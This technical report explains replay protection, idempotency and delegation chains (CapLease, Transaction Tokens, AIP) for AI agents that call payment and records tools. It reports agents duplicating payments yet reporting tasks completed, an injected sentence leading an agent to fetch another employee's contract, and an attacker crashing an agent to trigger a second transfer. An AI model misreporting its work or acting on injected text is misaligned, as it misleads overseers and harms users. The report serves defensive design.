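If the extra round trip takes 40 milliseconds and every call needs one, 212 calls take about eight and a half seconds longer. The server can instead include the next nonce in each response, so that only the first call needs the extra round trip. This works less well if the agent makes several calls at once, because each call then needs its own nonce.

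| | Identifier from the sender | Nonce from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks that must agree | Issuer's or client's, and server's | None |
| Extra round trip | None | One before the first call, possibly one for every call |
| Proofs prepared in advance | May work later | Fail |
| What the server must remember | Identifiers it has accepted | Nonces it has issued, or those already used |

A server nonce does not by itself make a proof single-use, because RFC 9449 lets a client use the same recently supplied nonce for several proofs. A thief can therefore repeat a captured proof until the server stops accepting its nonce. To prevent this, the server must either delete each nonce at its first use or also record `jti` values. Deletion, like insertion, must be atomic, because otherwise two processes could both find the nonce before either removes it.

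The method also suits only messages that the client signs for each request. The login service signs Ana's assertion before finance-records has issued a nonce, so her client would have to request a new assertion.

### What the standards require

The standards give receivers a way to detect reuse but mostly don't require them to use it. RFC 7519, the JSON Web Token standard, makes the token identifier, `jti`, optional. An issuer that includes it must make accidental duplicates very unlikely, and a receiver can use it to prevent replay but doesn't have to.

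*RFC 7523* (Jones, Campbell and Mortimore, 2015) covers JSON Web Tokens that a client presents to an authorization server to obtain an access token or to authenticate itself. The token identifier is optional here too. The server may keep a set of used identifiers for as long as the tokens are valid, but the standard does not require it to prevent replay. If the issuer and the server want single use, they must agree on it separately.

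OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, requires the `jti` check that RFC 7523 leaves optional, according to *RFC7523*, a manual page for the Python library Authlib. However, Curity's *JWT Assertions* describes a login server that requires every token to have a `jti` but enforces uniqueness only if an administrator turns on a setting. A developer therefore cannot tell from the presence of a `jti` whether the server checks it.

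DPoP proofs always contain a `jti`, but whether a server rejects a repeated proof depends on how strictly it enforces the rule against reuse. Ana's company can check this most reliably by sending the same assertion or proof to finance-records twice in a test and seeing whether the second attempt fails.

Single use can also conflict with what a client expects. For example, the draft allows a client to resubmit an ID-JAG, but if a vendor accepts each one only once, the client has to get a new one from the identity provider each time its access token expires.

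### A replay log that survives restarts

If finance-records keeps used identifiers only in memory, a restart erases them, and every used assertion that has not expired works again. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a broker for coding agents that avoids this problem. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach files, programs and the network only by sending signed requests to the broker. Each request contains a time and a random 128-bit nonce. The broker refuses a request if its time is outside a 30-second window, or if the broker has already seen its nonce or request identifier within that window. Before the broker accepts a request as authentic, it appends the nonce and request identifier to a log and waits until they are on disk.

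The broker also refuses requests signed before it started, but it still needs the log because it accepts times up to one second ahead of its own clock. Suppose a request stamped 12:00:00.8 arrives at 12:00:00.0, and the broker restarts at 12:00:00.5. The request's time is later than the restart, so the broker can recognize a copy as a replay only by checking the log.

Commey tested the broker with 74 scripted attacks, two of them replays. One resent a captured request, and the other did so after the broker restarted. The full system blocked both. Without the freshness checks, both succeeded even though the broker still checked signatures, so blocking replays depended on the record of used nonces. Removing authentication instead let in three other attacks (a false identity, an unknown key and an altered request), but neither replay.

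The restart attack is based on a flaw in an earlier version of the broker. The tests are limited because Commey wrote both the attacks and the system, and neither replay sends two copies at once. The broker should also withstand simultaneous copies, because it uses a lock to process one request at a time.

Most of the broker's delay comes from waiting for the disk. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, of which authentication, including the disk write, takes about 3.6. One client could read about 200 small files a second through the broker, and with up to 16 clients the total reached about 300. On similar hardware, finance-records would already be near that limit with its 200 assertions a second. Writing several identifiers to disk together would raise the limit, but the server would then have to handle requests in parallel and guard against the race.

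Commey found a related problem in the file that stores human approvals, each of which permits one action. Both the broker and the reviewer's tool can change this file. If the tool reads the file, the broker then marks an approval as used, and the tool saves its older copy, the approval becomes valid again. To prevent this, each program now locks the file from when it starts reading until it finishes writing.

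As with DPoP, an attacker who has taken over the agent can have it sign new requests. The log stops other programs on the computer that do not have the key from reusing a request they have captured.

A server can also do without a log on disk by refusing every assertion that it might have accepted before a restart. With a tolerance of 30 seconds, finance-records could have accepted assertions stamped up to 30 seconds ahead of its clock. If it restarts at 10:00:00, it must refuse any assertion issued at or before 10:00:30. Nobody could use it for about half a minute after each restart.

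### Several servers and one record

Suppose four copies of finance-records run behind a load balancer, and each keeps its own record of used assertions. After Ana's request reaches one of them, a thief with her assertion can still use it once at each of the other three. With 40 copies, the thief gets 39 calls. A test with a single server would not reveal this problem.

All copies of the server therefore need a shared store. The load balancer could instead send every request with the same identifier to the same copy, but this fails when the company adds or removes copies, because requests with some identifiers then go to a copy that has no record of them.

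Distance makes the record harder to share. If the company runs finance-records in Frankfurt and Singapore with a store in each, an identifier accepted in Frankfurt may take a fraction of a second to reach Singapore, and a copy of the assertion that gets there before the identifier will work. The company can send all insertions to one store, which slows down every call from the other region. Or it can give each region its own audience, so that Singapore refuses any assertion meant for Frankfurt. This needs no communication between the regions, but the client has to know which region it will use before it requests the assertion.

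A backup store can cause the same problem. If the main store fails before copying its latest entries to the backup, finance-records will accept the assertions in those entries again.

### When the store does not answer

If the shared store is down, finance-records can either refuse every call or run calls without the check. Refusing keeps replay protection in place, but every tool stops working when the store does. Running the calls lets Ana keep working, but an attacker who can overload the store can then turn off replay protection whenever he wants.

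While the store of used assertions is down, a company might treat some tools differently from others. It could let the agent keep reading invoices that Ana is allowed to see, but refuse changes to suppliers' bank details until the store is back. For reads, the expiry time still limits how long a stolen assertion works, but a thief could copy many invoices in those minutes.

The store may also receive an insertion but fail to confirm it, so finance-records cannot determine whether the identifier is in the store. If finance-records retries the insertion and finds the identifier there, the entry could have come from its first attempt or from a replay. It could label each insertion with a random value and, on a retry, check whether the stored label matches the one it used. It is simpler to refuse the call and have the client request a new assertion.

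### Clocks that are wrong

With a 60-second assertion lifetime and a 30-second clock tolerance, finance-records refuses new assertions if the login service's clock is more than 30 seconds fast, because they appear to have been issued in the future. If the clock is slow, new assertions work until the error reaches 90 seconds, when they arrive already expired. Both errors lock employees out without giving an attacker access.

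An error in the server's own clock is more dangerous. Suppose finance-records' clock jumps ahead by ten minutes and the server deletes identifiers that seem to have expired. When an administrator corrects the clock, the assertions become acceptable again, but the record of their use is gone. The same happens on a smaller scale if the store deletes entries by its own clock and that clock runs ahead of the server's. Keeping entries a little longer than necessary covers small differences. After a large correction, finance-records should treat the record as lost, as it would after a restart without a log.

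### A legitimate retry

Networks fail, so clients often resend a request when they get no answer. Suppose Ana's agent marks invoice-0412 as reconciled, and the connection drops before the response arrives. Her client repeats the request with the same assertion, and finance-records refuses it because the assertion's identifier is already in its record, although no attacker is involved.

The server can't distinguish this retry from a replay. The IETF therefore recommends that clients sign a new DPoP proof for every attempt, even for requests that would normally be safe to repeat. It also warns that clients with frequent network errors may have more trouble with servers that enforce nonces strictly. A client that uses single-use assertions has to get a new one from the login service for each retry.

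The refusal also leaves the client unsure whether finance-records completed the call or crashed after recording the identifier. The client can retry a read with a new assertion, but retrying a change could carry out the action twice, because the new assertion has a new identifier and the record lists only the assertions finance-records has accepted, not the actions it has completed.

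## Retries that spend one approval twice

Suppose Ana approves one transfer of $500 to a supplier. Her agent receives a single-use token, the payment service accepts it, and the money leaves the company's account. The connection drops before the acknowledgement reaches the agent, so the agent can't tell whether the transfer succeeded and requests it again. The issuer still has Ana's approval on file, so it creates a new single-use token, and the supplier receives another $500.

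In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic replay" for cases where a system issues, accepts or carries out one approval more often than the person allowed, even though each token works only once.

The payment service's store of used identifiers can't stop a retry from using one approval twice, because the second token has a new identifier. The issuer could refuse to create that token, but only if it keeps a permanent record of the approval and how many uses remain.

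### How CapLease identifies an approval

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps this record in a ledger. It takes over after another component has checked that the agent may make the call and Ana has confirmed it. The ledger identifies her approval by three values, *α* = (*σ*, *e*, *b*):

- The action identity *σ* combines the principal, the operation, all its arguments and the resource it affects. Here these are Ana, a transfer, the amount and payee, and the company's account.
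- The confirmation event *e* is an identifier for the occasion on which Ana approved this action.
- The budget *b* is the number of times she allowed it, in this case one.

The ledger allows only one record for each combination of *σ* and *e*. If the agent requests the transfer again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record and no additional budget.

The record also states which program may carry out the action, in which session, and until when. These details restrict the approval but don't identify it, so an agent can't get a second approval by restarting in a new session.

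### From issued to committed

Each permitted use is a slot, which starts in the state "issued". Before sending the payment, the agent's software must change the slot to "prepared". A SQL database can do this in one step:

```
UPDATE slots SET state = 'prepared'
WHERE record = 'r-5182' AND slot = 1 AND state = 'issued';
```

If two processes try at the same time, the database changes the row for only one of them, and the other must stop. Revocation uses the same ledger, so Ana can cancel the transfer only until the software has prepared the slot.

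Preparing the slot also produces an idempotency key, a label that makes the payment service return its first result when it receives the same request again. CapLease computes the key as *k* = *H*(*ν* ‖ *j* ‖ tool), a hash of the record's identifier *ν*, the slot's number *j* and the tool's name, so every retry for the same slot has the same key. The service's receipt must contain *k*, and the ledger checks this before marking the slot "committed".

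Ana's transfer would go through these steps:

| Event | Slot | Supplier has received |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the transfer, and the ledger creates a record with a budget of one | Issued | $0 |
| The agent's software prepares the slot and gets *k* | Prepared | $0 |
| The software sends the transfer with *k*, and the service pays | Prepared | $500 |
| The connection drops before the receipt arrives | Prepared | $500 |
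| The agent requests the transfer again, and the ledger returns the existing record | Prepared | $500 |
| The software sends the transfer again with *k*, and the service returns the first receipt | Prepared | $500 |
| The ledger finds *k* in the receipt | Committed | $500 |

A prepared slot means only that the payment may have happened. If the software had crashed just before sending the transfer, the ledger would look the same. Sending the transfer with the key *k* is right in both cases, because the service pays if it has no record of *k* and otherwise returns the old receipt.

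The ledger can't achieve this alone, because it usually can't share a transaction with the payment service. If the service ignores *k*, the retry in the sixth row moves another $500, although the ledger still shows one use. For the numbers of effects, admissions and issued slots, Xu and colleagues show that

*N*(effect) ≤ *N*(admit) ≤ *N*(issue) ≤ *b*.

The ledger guarantees the second and third inequalities. The first also depends on the service honouring the key.

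### What the receiving service must do

Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard way to send such keys. The service should respond as follows:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| New key | Process the request normally |
| Known key, first request finished | Return the first result, even if it was an error |
| Known key, first request still running | Return a conflict error |
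| Known key, different contents | Return an error |

The rule for the last case prevents the agent from receiving a $500 receipt for a $900 transfer. The service can detect the difference by storing a checksum of the original request. Version 07 of the proposal expired in April 2026, but Stripe, PayPal, Adyen and other payment companies already have their own versions of the mechanism.

The service must reserve the key before it starts the payment, just as finance-records must record an assertion's identifier before it runs a call. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that, when a request arrives, checks only for a completed payment with the same key. If a retry arrives before the first payment completes, the service can pay the supplier twice under one key.

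Finance-records can store the identifier in the same transaction as a change to its own database, such as marking an invoice as reconciled. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which a simultaneous duplicate waits for the first transaction to finish. If that transaction succeeds, the duplicate gets the first transaction's stored receipt, and if it fails, the duplicate may run. This doesn't work for a bank transfer, because the bank's system is outside the transaction.

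Developers of MCP servers have to add this protection themselves. In May, the US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* suggests a test for an agent that submits access requests. The tester simulates a timeout after the system has saved a request, repeats the request, and checks that only one request exists and that the retry returns the original tracking number.

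### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions. They combined each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds, which produced 10,152 trajectories (recorded agent runs).

| What happened to the first call | Agent requested an equivalent action again |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
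| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |
| All | 39.8% |

The agents made 4,036 repeated requests. A system that tracked only token identifiers rejected every used token but issued a new one for each of these requests, while CapLease issued no new tokens for them.

These rates don't show how often agents would pay twice in practice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counted actual duplicates in a simulation of six services. When an action had succeeded but a timeout hid the result, six leading models repeated it in only 0.5% of cases. They had been instructed to do everything exactly once, and they usually looked up the outcome first. Two weaker models repeated the action in 18% of cases.

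The leading models did much worse when the first request was delayed and took effect later. They checked for its effect, found none, and retried, causing a duplicate in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of cases ended in a duplicate, and the agent received no error to warn it. Across Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, so Ana might first learn of the second $500 from the bank statement.

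### What the CapLease tests measured

Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of control on 282 scripted workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent may take an action. SUDP, a protocol by Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), uses a single-use grant for one exact operation and keeps the password or key it needs away from the agent. The table shows how often each failure got through:

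| System | Unauthorised first action | Arguments changed | Fresh token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without an authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
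| Server Ledger with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The workflows were designed to include these failures, so the figures show which failures a system can stop, not how common they are. A company needs both kinds of control, because without an authority check, CapLease still lets an action that nobody should have approved run once.

SUDP's result depends on how a company uses the protocol. In the test, the system derived two grants from the same confirmation. Yu and colleagues describe the user signing each grant together with a fresh value. If Ana has to sign personally, a second grant needs a second signature from her. The failure can still occur if software issues grants from an approval she gave earlier.

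In their concurrency tests, Xu and colleagues had eight processes try to spend the same approval at once, for each of the 282 actions. No approval went over its budget. They also ran 28,200 races in which one thread revoked an approval while another prepared it, and found no violations.

They then killed and restarted processes on 12,000 schedules that covered twelve points of failure. No used approval became available again, and no duplicate effect occurred as long as the receiving service honoured the key. With a service that ignored keys, duplicates occurred when a process died after the action but before the receipt.

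A system could pass all these tests by refusing everything. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues checked 1,128 legitimate combinations of action and budget, with budgets of one, two, five and ten. The system allowed the full budget in every case. Issuing, preparing and committing together took an average of 0.92 milliseconds.

The authors wrote both the system and its tests, and the tests assume that the ledger never loses data. As with the store of used identifiers, restoring an old backup could make a spent approval valid again.

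CapLease also relies on correct descriptions of the tools. Xu and colleagues tested this on 9,584 security cases. When they labelled tools that change data as read-only, 9,302 unsafe actions got through. Signing the labels would not have helped, because they were wrong from the start.

### An ordinary ledger works equally well

The Server Ledger in the table has the same records, states and transactions as CapLease, but it sends the agent's software only a reference to the record. The software then has to call the server to validate each step. CapLease instead sends the software a manifest, a copy of the approval's details with an authentication code, which other components can inspect.

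Both designs blocked every replay in all the tests that compared them, including those of concurrency, crashes and revocation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the permanent record, not from the form of the token. Ana's company therefore doesn't need a new token format to prevent a second transfer. A database table with a unique index on the action and confirmation, a conditional update for each slot and a stable idempotency key would be enough if every payment goes through the table.

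### Two payments that are both wanted

Suppose the supplier sends two $500 invoices on the same day, and Ana wants to pay both. If the transfer tool takes the invoice number as an argument, the payments have different action identities. If it doesn't, their action identities are the same, and only the confirmation event distinguishes them. Ana approves twice, so the ledger creates two records with two idempotency keys, and both payments go through.

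This works only if one decision always produces one confirmation identifier. If Ana taps "approve", loses her connection and taps again, the server must return the same identifier both times. If it created a new identifier for each tap, one decision would result in two payments.

A simpler method calculates the key from the request itself, without confirmations. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a hash of the agent, the type of action, the contents and a time period as the key. With one-hour periods, payments at 9:10 and 9:40 for two different invoices could get the same key, and the service would drop the second. If the agent sends a payment at 9:59 and retries at 10:01, the two attempts get different keys and the supplier receives the money twice. A longer period makes double payments less likely but dropped payments more likely.

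A larger budget has a drawback too. If Ana approves up to two transfers and the agent wrongly treats a retry as the second one, the supplier gets $1,000, and the ledger correctly shows that the agent stayed within its budget.

### One payment written in different ways

An agent may write a retry differently from the original call, for example by giving the amount as `500.00` instead of `500`, or the supplier's name instead of its account number. The ledger must convert both versions to one standard form before comparing them. Xu and colleagues call this canonicalisation, and their system refuses calls whose meaning is ambiguous.

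The test covered 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of calls with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the number of equivalent pairs that the system failed to match from about 45 (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%). The system matched none of the pairs with different effects.

A missed match may not lead directly to a second payment, because CapLease also checks that the confirmation belongs to the action and should refuse a call that appears to be new. But Ana may then get another approval request for $500 and grant it, believing that the first transfer failed. The approval page should show any recent payment to the same supplier whose outcome is still unknown.

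An attacker can provoke such a retry. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payee who also runs a service that the agent calls to confirm receipts. After receiving $500, he returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The agent's framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then writes the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

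Zheng and colleagues tested one model with simulated services. All ten restored runs produced a duplicate, while ten runs without a restore produced none. They propose keeping a log outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring fields such as reference numbers. An equivalent call would get the recorded response, and a different one would need an explicit decision to start a new branch. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make mistakes or an attacker could mislead it.

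CapLease avoids the problem of the new reference number because the ledger, not the model, supplies the key. Li's results support this choice. In a version of the simulation where every service accepted keys, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two retries, for example by adding `-retry1`, and both caused duplicates. So did 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key.

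### Services without idempotency keys

Many services don't accept an idempotency key. The agent can then check whether the first payment went through, but *RetryBench* (2026) points out that an empty result could mean the payment failed, is still running, or finished but hasn't appeared in the records yet.

Li proves that an agent cannot rule out a duplicate transfer by looking up whether the first one took effect before retrying. If the first transfer is delayed, every lookup made before it takes effect gives the same answer as if it had never run. The agent must eventually repeat a failed transfer to complete the task, so it will also repeat a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

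Waiting before checking whether a request took effect helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When requests in Li's simulation took effect after exactly 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds led to the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to the right result in only 84%, and the average task took almost 50 minutes. When every service supported keys and the software attached them, 94% succeeded in an average of 1.5 minutes.

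Without a key or a known maximum delay, the ledger should leave the slot prepared and block further attempts until a person has checked with the bank. In Li's simulation, leading models duplicated 13% of actions that they had no way to look up, compared with about 30% where a lookup was available. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator instead of trusting an empty result.

### Keys that expire before the retry

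Services that accept keys keep them for a limited time. Chargebee keeps them for 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*), Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. Suppose the company's payment software crashes at six on Friday evening and restarts at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The ledger still has a prepared slot with the right key, but all three services could treat the retry as a new request.

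Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, reproduced this failure in ordinary payment software, without an agent. The test program charged a customer. Sharma then killed the program and restarted it after the simulated payment service had deleted the key. The program sent the same order with the same key and charged the customer again. In a second run, the service kept the key longer, and the customer paid once.

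The company must therefore compare each service's key lifetime with the longest outage it expects, including the time its software needs to clear the backlog. The ledger should also store the key's expiry time with the slot and stop automatic retries after that time. In *Advanced error handling*, Stripe similarly advises customers to retry with the same key for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened to the original payment.

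## Keeping the person identified across agents and organisations

Some of North's September invoices came on paper, and the company has only scans of them, which it keeps in an archive. ledger-assistant can't read scans, so it hands this part of Ana's task to a second agent, scan-reader, which fetches each scan from the archive and extracts the amount. The archive now has to decide whether to release documents to a program that Ana never chose.

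### How Ana disappears

The simplest way for scan-reader to reach the archive is to request a token in its own name:

```
{"iss": "https://login.company.example",
 "sub": "scan-reader",
 "aud": "https://archive.company.example"}
```

The token is genuine, but it doesn't identify Ana. Because scan-reader works for several departments, the archive has to let it read everything any of them might need, including scanned employment contracts. If the hidden sentence leads ledger-assistant to ask for Ben's contract, scan-reader fetches it with its own broad rights, which makes it a confused deputy. The archive's log records only "scan-reader", so an auditor can't tell whose task led to the request.

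ledger-assistant could add "this is for Ana" to the message it sends to scan-reader. But a model writes that message, so the name in it is no better as evidence than the original `user_id` argument.

### Nested actor claims

Suppose that the software around ledger-assistant also sends scan-reader a signed token for Ana. scan-reader's software can then use Token Exchange, as finance-records did when it needed the archive, to get a token that the archive accepts. The login service keeps Ana as the subject and wraps the new actor around the earlier one:

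```
{"iss": "https://login.company.example",
 "sub": "ana",
 "act": {"sub": "scan-reader",
         "act": {"sub": "ledger-assistant"}},
 "aud": "https://archive.company.example"}
```

The innermost `act` names the first agent and the outermost names the one now making the request. A third agent would add another layer.

| How scan-reader gets its token | Whose rights the archive checks | Log entry |
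|---|---|---|
| In its own name | scan-reader's | "scan-reader" |
| By exchange, without actor claims | Ana's | "Ana" |
| By exchange, with nested actor claims | Ana's, and whether scan-reader may act for her | "scan-reader, after ledger-assistant, for Ana" |

When the token names Ana as its subject, the archive will not release Ben's contract. It would still release any scan that Ana is allowed to read, so the token also has to include the limits of her purpose.

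The inner layers are useful mainly to auditors. The Token Exchange standard by Jones and colleagues requires services to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors only as information. So an archive that follows the standard can't refuse a request on the grounds that a distrusted agent started it.

### Transaction Tokens inside one company

A request that enters a company may pass through a dozen internal services. If each service receives Ana's access token, a break-in at any one of them exposes the token. If the services pass along only her name, a compromised service can substitute someone else's.

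Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose replacing the access token at the company's edge with a short-lived signed token for one transaction:

1. ledger-assistant calls the company's gateway with Ana's access token.
2. The gateway sends that token to the transaction token service. It adds the scope it needs and any details that must not change on the way, such as the month of the invoices.
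3. The token service issues a transaction token with Ana as the subject.
4. The gateway forwards the request with the new token. Each internal service verifies the token before acting and passes it on to the next.

A trust domain (a group of systems under common security controls) has exactly one such token service. The tokens last minutes at most. Tulshibagwale and colleagues also want the tokens to include the purpose of the transaction, defined as narrowly as the company can.

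Two of the draft's provisions leave much to the token service's own rules. First, the service may issue a transaction token that outlasts the access token it received, so an access token for Ana that expires at 9:05 could produce a transaction token that works until 9:08. Second, an internal program may start a transaction without an outside request, on behalf of a user it selects. A scheduler could use this to run a nightly job in Ana's name, but an attacker who took over the scheduler could select Ben instead, unless the token service restricts which users the scheduler may name.

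### What changes at each handover

Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, extends the design with a claim called `agentic_ctx`, which describes the agents involved. Before scan-reader calls the archive, its software presents the current transaction token to the token service and gets a replacement:

| Claim | First token | Replacement for scan-reader | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Ana | Ana | Fixed |
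| `act` | ledger-assistant | ledger-assistant | Fixed |
| `txn`, the transaction's identifier | `r-2209` | `r-2209` | Fixed |
| `scope` | Read records and scans | Read scans | May only narrow |
| `originator` | ledger-assistant | ledger-assistant | Fixed |
| `proximate_agent` | ledger-assistant | scan-reader | Replaced |
| `hop_count` | 1 | 2 | Rises by one |

`originator` also covers agents that work without a person, so it does not simply repeat `act`. If ledger-assistant starts a job on a schedule and logs in as itself, the token has no `act` claim and normally names the agent as its subject. The archive can then detect that no human delegated the request.

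Raut is mainly concerned about what he calls identity laundering, in which an untrusted outside agent gets a trusted internal agent to make a request on its behalf. A company can give each agent an assurance level and have the token carry the lowest level in the chain. If ledger-assistant came from an outside supplier and had a low level, the token would stay at "low" after a scan-reader with a high level took over, and the archive could refuse to release sensitive scans. The level is optional, and each company has to define its own scale.

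The token service also refuses to issue a replacement once `hop_count` exceeds a set maximum, which stops agents that keep handing a task back and forth. The count is reliable only if every agent requests a replacement. If scan-reader forwards the token it received, the token that reaches the archive records one hop and names ledger-assistant. To detect this, the archive could authenticate the program that opened the connection and compare its identity with `proximate_agent`.

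Raut requires the software around the model to handle all of these exchanges without giving the model access to them. But a token contains no evidence that the company followed this rule, so the archive has to trust that it did.

With three or more agents, the agent fields name only the first and the latest. The token also lists the programs that requested it, but Raut relies on the token service's log for the complete chain of agents. An auditor would look up `r-2209` there. If the company doesn't keep that log, or an attacker can edit it, the auditor would find it hard to identify the agents in the middle.

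The base specification is far along in the IETF's standards process. Version 11 is dated 30 July 2026. The OAuth working group has reached consensus and plans to submit the document in December to the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards. The agent extension is much less settled. Version 03 appeared in October 2026 as an informational document and expires on 4 May 2027. In May 2026, the IETF's tracker listed Raut's previous version as an individual draft with no working group backing.

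### A chain from another organisation

Suppose finance-records again belongs to an accounting-software vendor. The vendor's server receives a token that lists scan-reader as the agent currently acting for Ana and ledger-assistant as the one before it. The vendor doesn't know either agent, and another customer may also have an agent called ledger-assistant.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to express such a chain. Many services infer the agent from the registered application that obtained the token, which fails when one application runs several agents or when the request passes through intermediaries. The draft also supplies the rules on actors that the ID-JAG specification leaves open.

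In his format, each actor has an issuer as well as a name:

```
"act": {"iss": "https://login.company.example",
        "sub": "ledger-assistant",
        "sub_profile": "ai_agent"}
```

This `iss` identifies the organisation that assigned these names, which may differ from the issuer of the whole token. It lets the vendor distinguish between two customers' agents that have the same name. `sub_profile` gives the type of actor, so the vendor can apply stricter rules to AI agents than to ordinary services.

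According to McGuinness, the vendor's authorization server should then validate the assertion, decide whether it trusts the issuer, check that this actor may act for Ana, verify that the presenter holds the right key, and enforce a limit on the chain's length. If all of this succeeds, the server issues its own token that preserves the chain.

McGuinness explicitly leaves out of the format how one organisation decides to trust another's issuer and how a person authorises a particular agent. The signature on the token proves only that the latest issuer vouches for the chain. An attacker who controls that issuer can remove an agent from the chain or invent one, and the vendor's checks will still pass.

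A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), would have each issuer sign a receipt for the agent it added and link the receipts. The vendor could then verify earlier steps without relying only on the latest issuer, but it would still need a reason to trust each issuer that signed a receipt.

The two drafts that extend transaction tokens also use `act` in incompatible ways. Raut's draft keeps the first agent in `act` throughout, while McGuinness's adds a new outer layer when another actor takes over. If scan-reader makes the request, the outermost name is ledger-assistant under Raut's rules and scan-reader under McGuinness's. An archive built for one format would log the wrong agent if it received the other, and might apply the wrong rules. A company should use the same draft for all its services.

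McGuinness's draft is also an individual proposal. Version 00 is dated 30 April 2026 and was due to expire on 1 November. The specification for passing on the person's identity, OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains, is closer to standardisation. It had IESG approval and was awaiting publication in June, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026). Companies may therefore have a standard way to identify Ana to a vendor well before they have one for identifying her agents.

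### Delegating without asking the issuer

In all the designs so far, an agent needs a central service before it can pass on narrower authority. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, removes that step. In the Agent Identity Protocol, published in March, a token is a chain of signed blocks to which its holder can add. Ana's task might produce this chain:

```
Block 0   signer:  Ana's login service
          tools:   invoices.read, scans.read, email.send
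          budget:  500 cents      max depth: 3      expires: 09:30

Block 1   signer:  ledger-assistant
          to:      scan-reader
          tools:   scans.read
          budget:  100 cents
          context: "read scanned invoices for September"

Block 2   signer:  scan-reader
          status:  completed      cost: 3 cents
          result:  <hash of the extracted amounts>
```

ledger-assistant signs Block 1 with its own key and sends the chain to scan-reader, without contacting the login service. The archive verifies every signature and applies the restrictions in every block. Adding a block can therefore remove permissions but never restore them. If scan-reader tries to send an e-mail, Block 0 allows it but Block 1 does not, and the request fails. A chain that is longer than Block 0 permits fails too.

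The archive needs the agents' public keys to verify the signatures. A long-lived agent publishes its key at a web address under its owner's domain. A short-lived helper's name is its public key, so an agent can create a helper and give it narrow authority that expires after a few minutes. The protocol uses an ordinary signed JSON Web Token for a single step without further delegation.

The chain identifies Ana only if Block 0 identifies her. In Prakash's three-step example, the root identity is an orchestrating program, and in his longer walkthrough it is a system that acts for an unnamed human. An archive that receives such a chain can trace every agent but not the employee who asked for the scan. The company would have to add Ana's name to Block 0 and make the archive check her rights.

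### What Prakash measured

Prakash tested versions in Python and Rust on one computer:

| Measurement | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a single-step token | 0.189 ms | 0.049 ms |
| Verifying a chain with five delegations | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |
| Size of a single-step token | 356 bytes | 356 bytes |
| Size of a chain with five delegations | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes |

Over HTTP on the same machine, the protocol added about 0.2 milliseconds to an MCP tool call. In ten runs of a task that one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took an average of 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or less than 0.1%. The tests did not include a comparison with a working OAuth server, so they don't measure how much time an agent saves by not contacting one.

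Prakash also ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600. Plain signed tokens stopped four kinds: using a tool outside the granted scope, presenting an expired token, using the wrong key and altering the token. They missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation with an empty `context` field, as expected, because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. Repeating each attack 100 times also adds little evidence, because a signature check gives the same result each time.

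The `context` field looks like a declared purpose, but the archive checks only that it isn't empty. An agent could write "work", and the request would pass.

### What the chain leaves to other controls

A budget in the chain limits only one token, and nobody adds up the spending across tokens. With a budget of 500 cents, ledger-assistant could give ten helpers budgets of 100 cents each. Every chain would be valid, but together the helpers could spend 1,000 cents. The company needs a policy engine or a ledger outside the tokens to track the total, as it did to stop one approval from being used to pay a supplier twice.

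Prakash leaves several other problems to surrounding systems. The protocol does not stop an agent from misusing tools it is allowed to call, or two agents from colluding within their permissions. A thief can replay a captured chain until it expires. Completion blocks contain the agent's own account of its work, so scan-reader could sign a false amount. A second party can countersign the result, but the protocol does not require it.

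Withdrawing authority is also harder without a central service. Prakash recommends lifetimes under an hour instead of revocation, and neither of his implementations checks a list of revoked keys.

| | Nested actor claims | Transaction Tokens for agents | Agent Identity Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a handover requires | Login service | Transaction token service | The current holder's key |
| Agents named in the agent fields | All | First and latest | All |
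| How the company stops further handovers | Refuses the next exchange | Refuses the next replacement | Waits for the token to expire |
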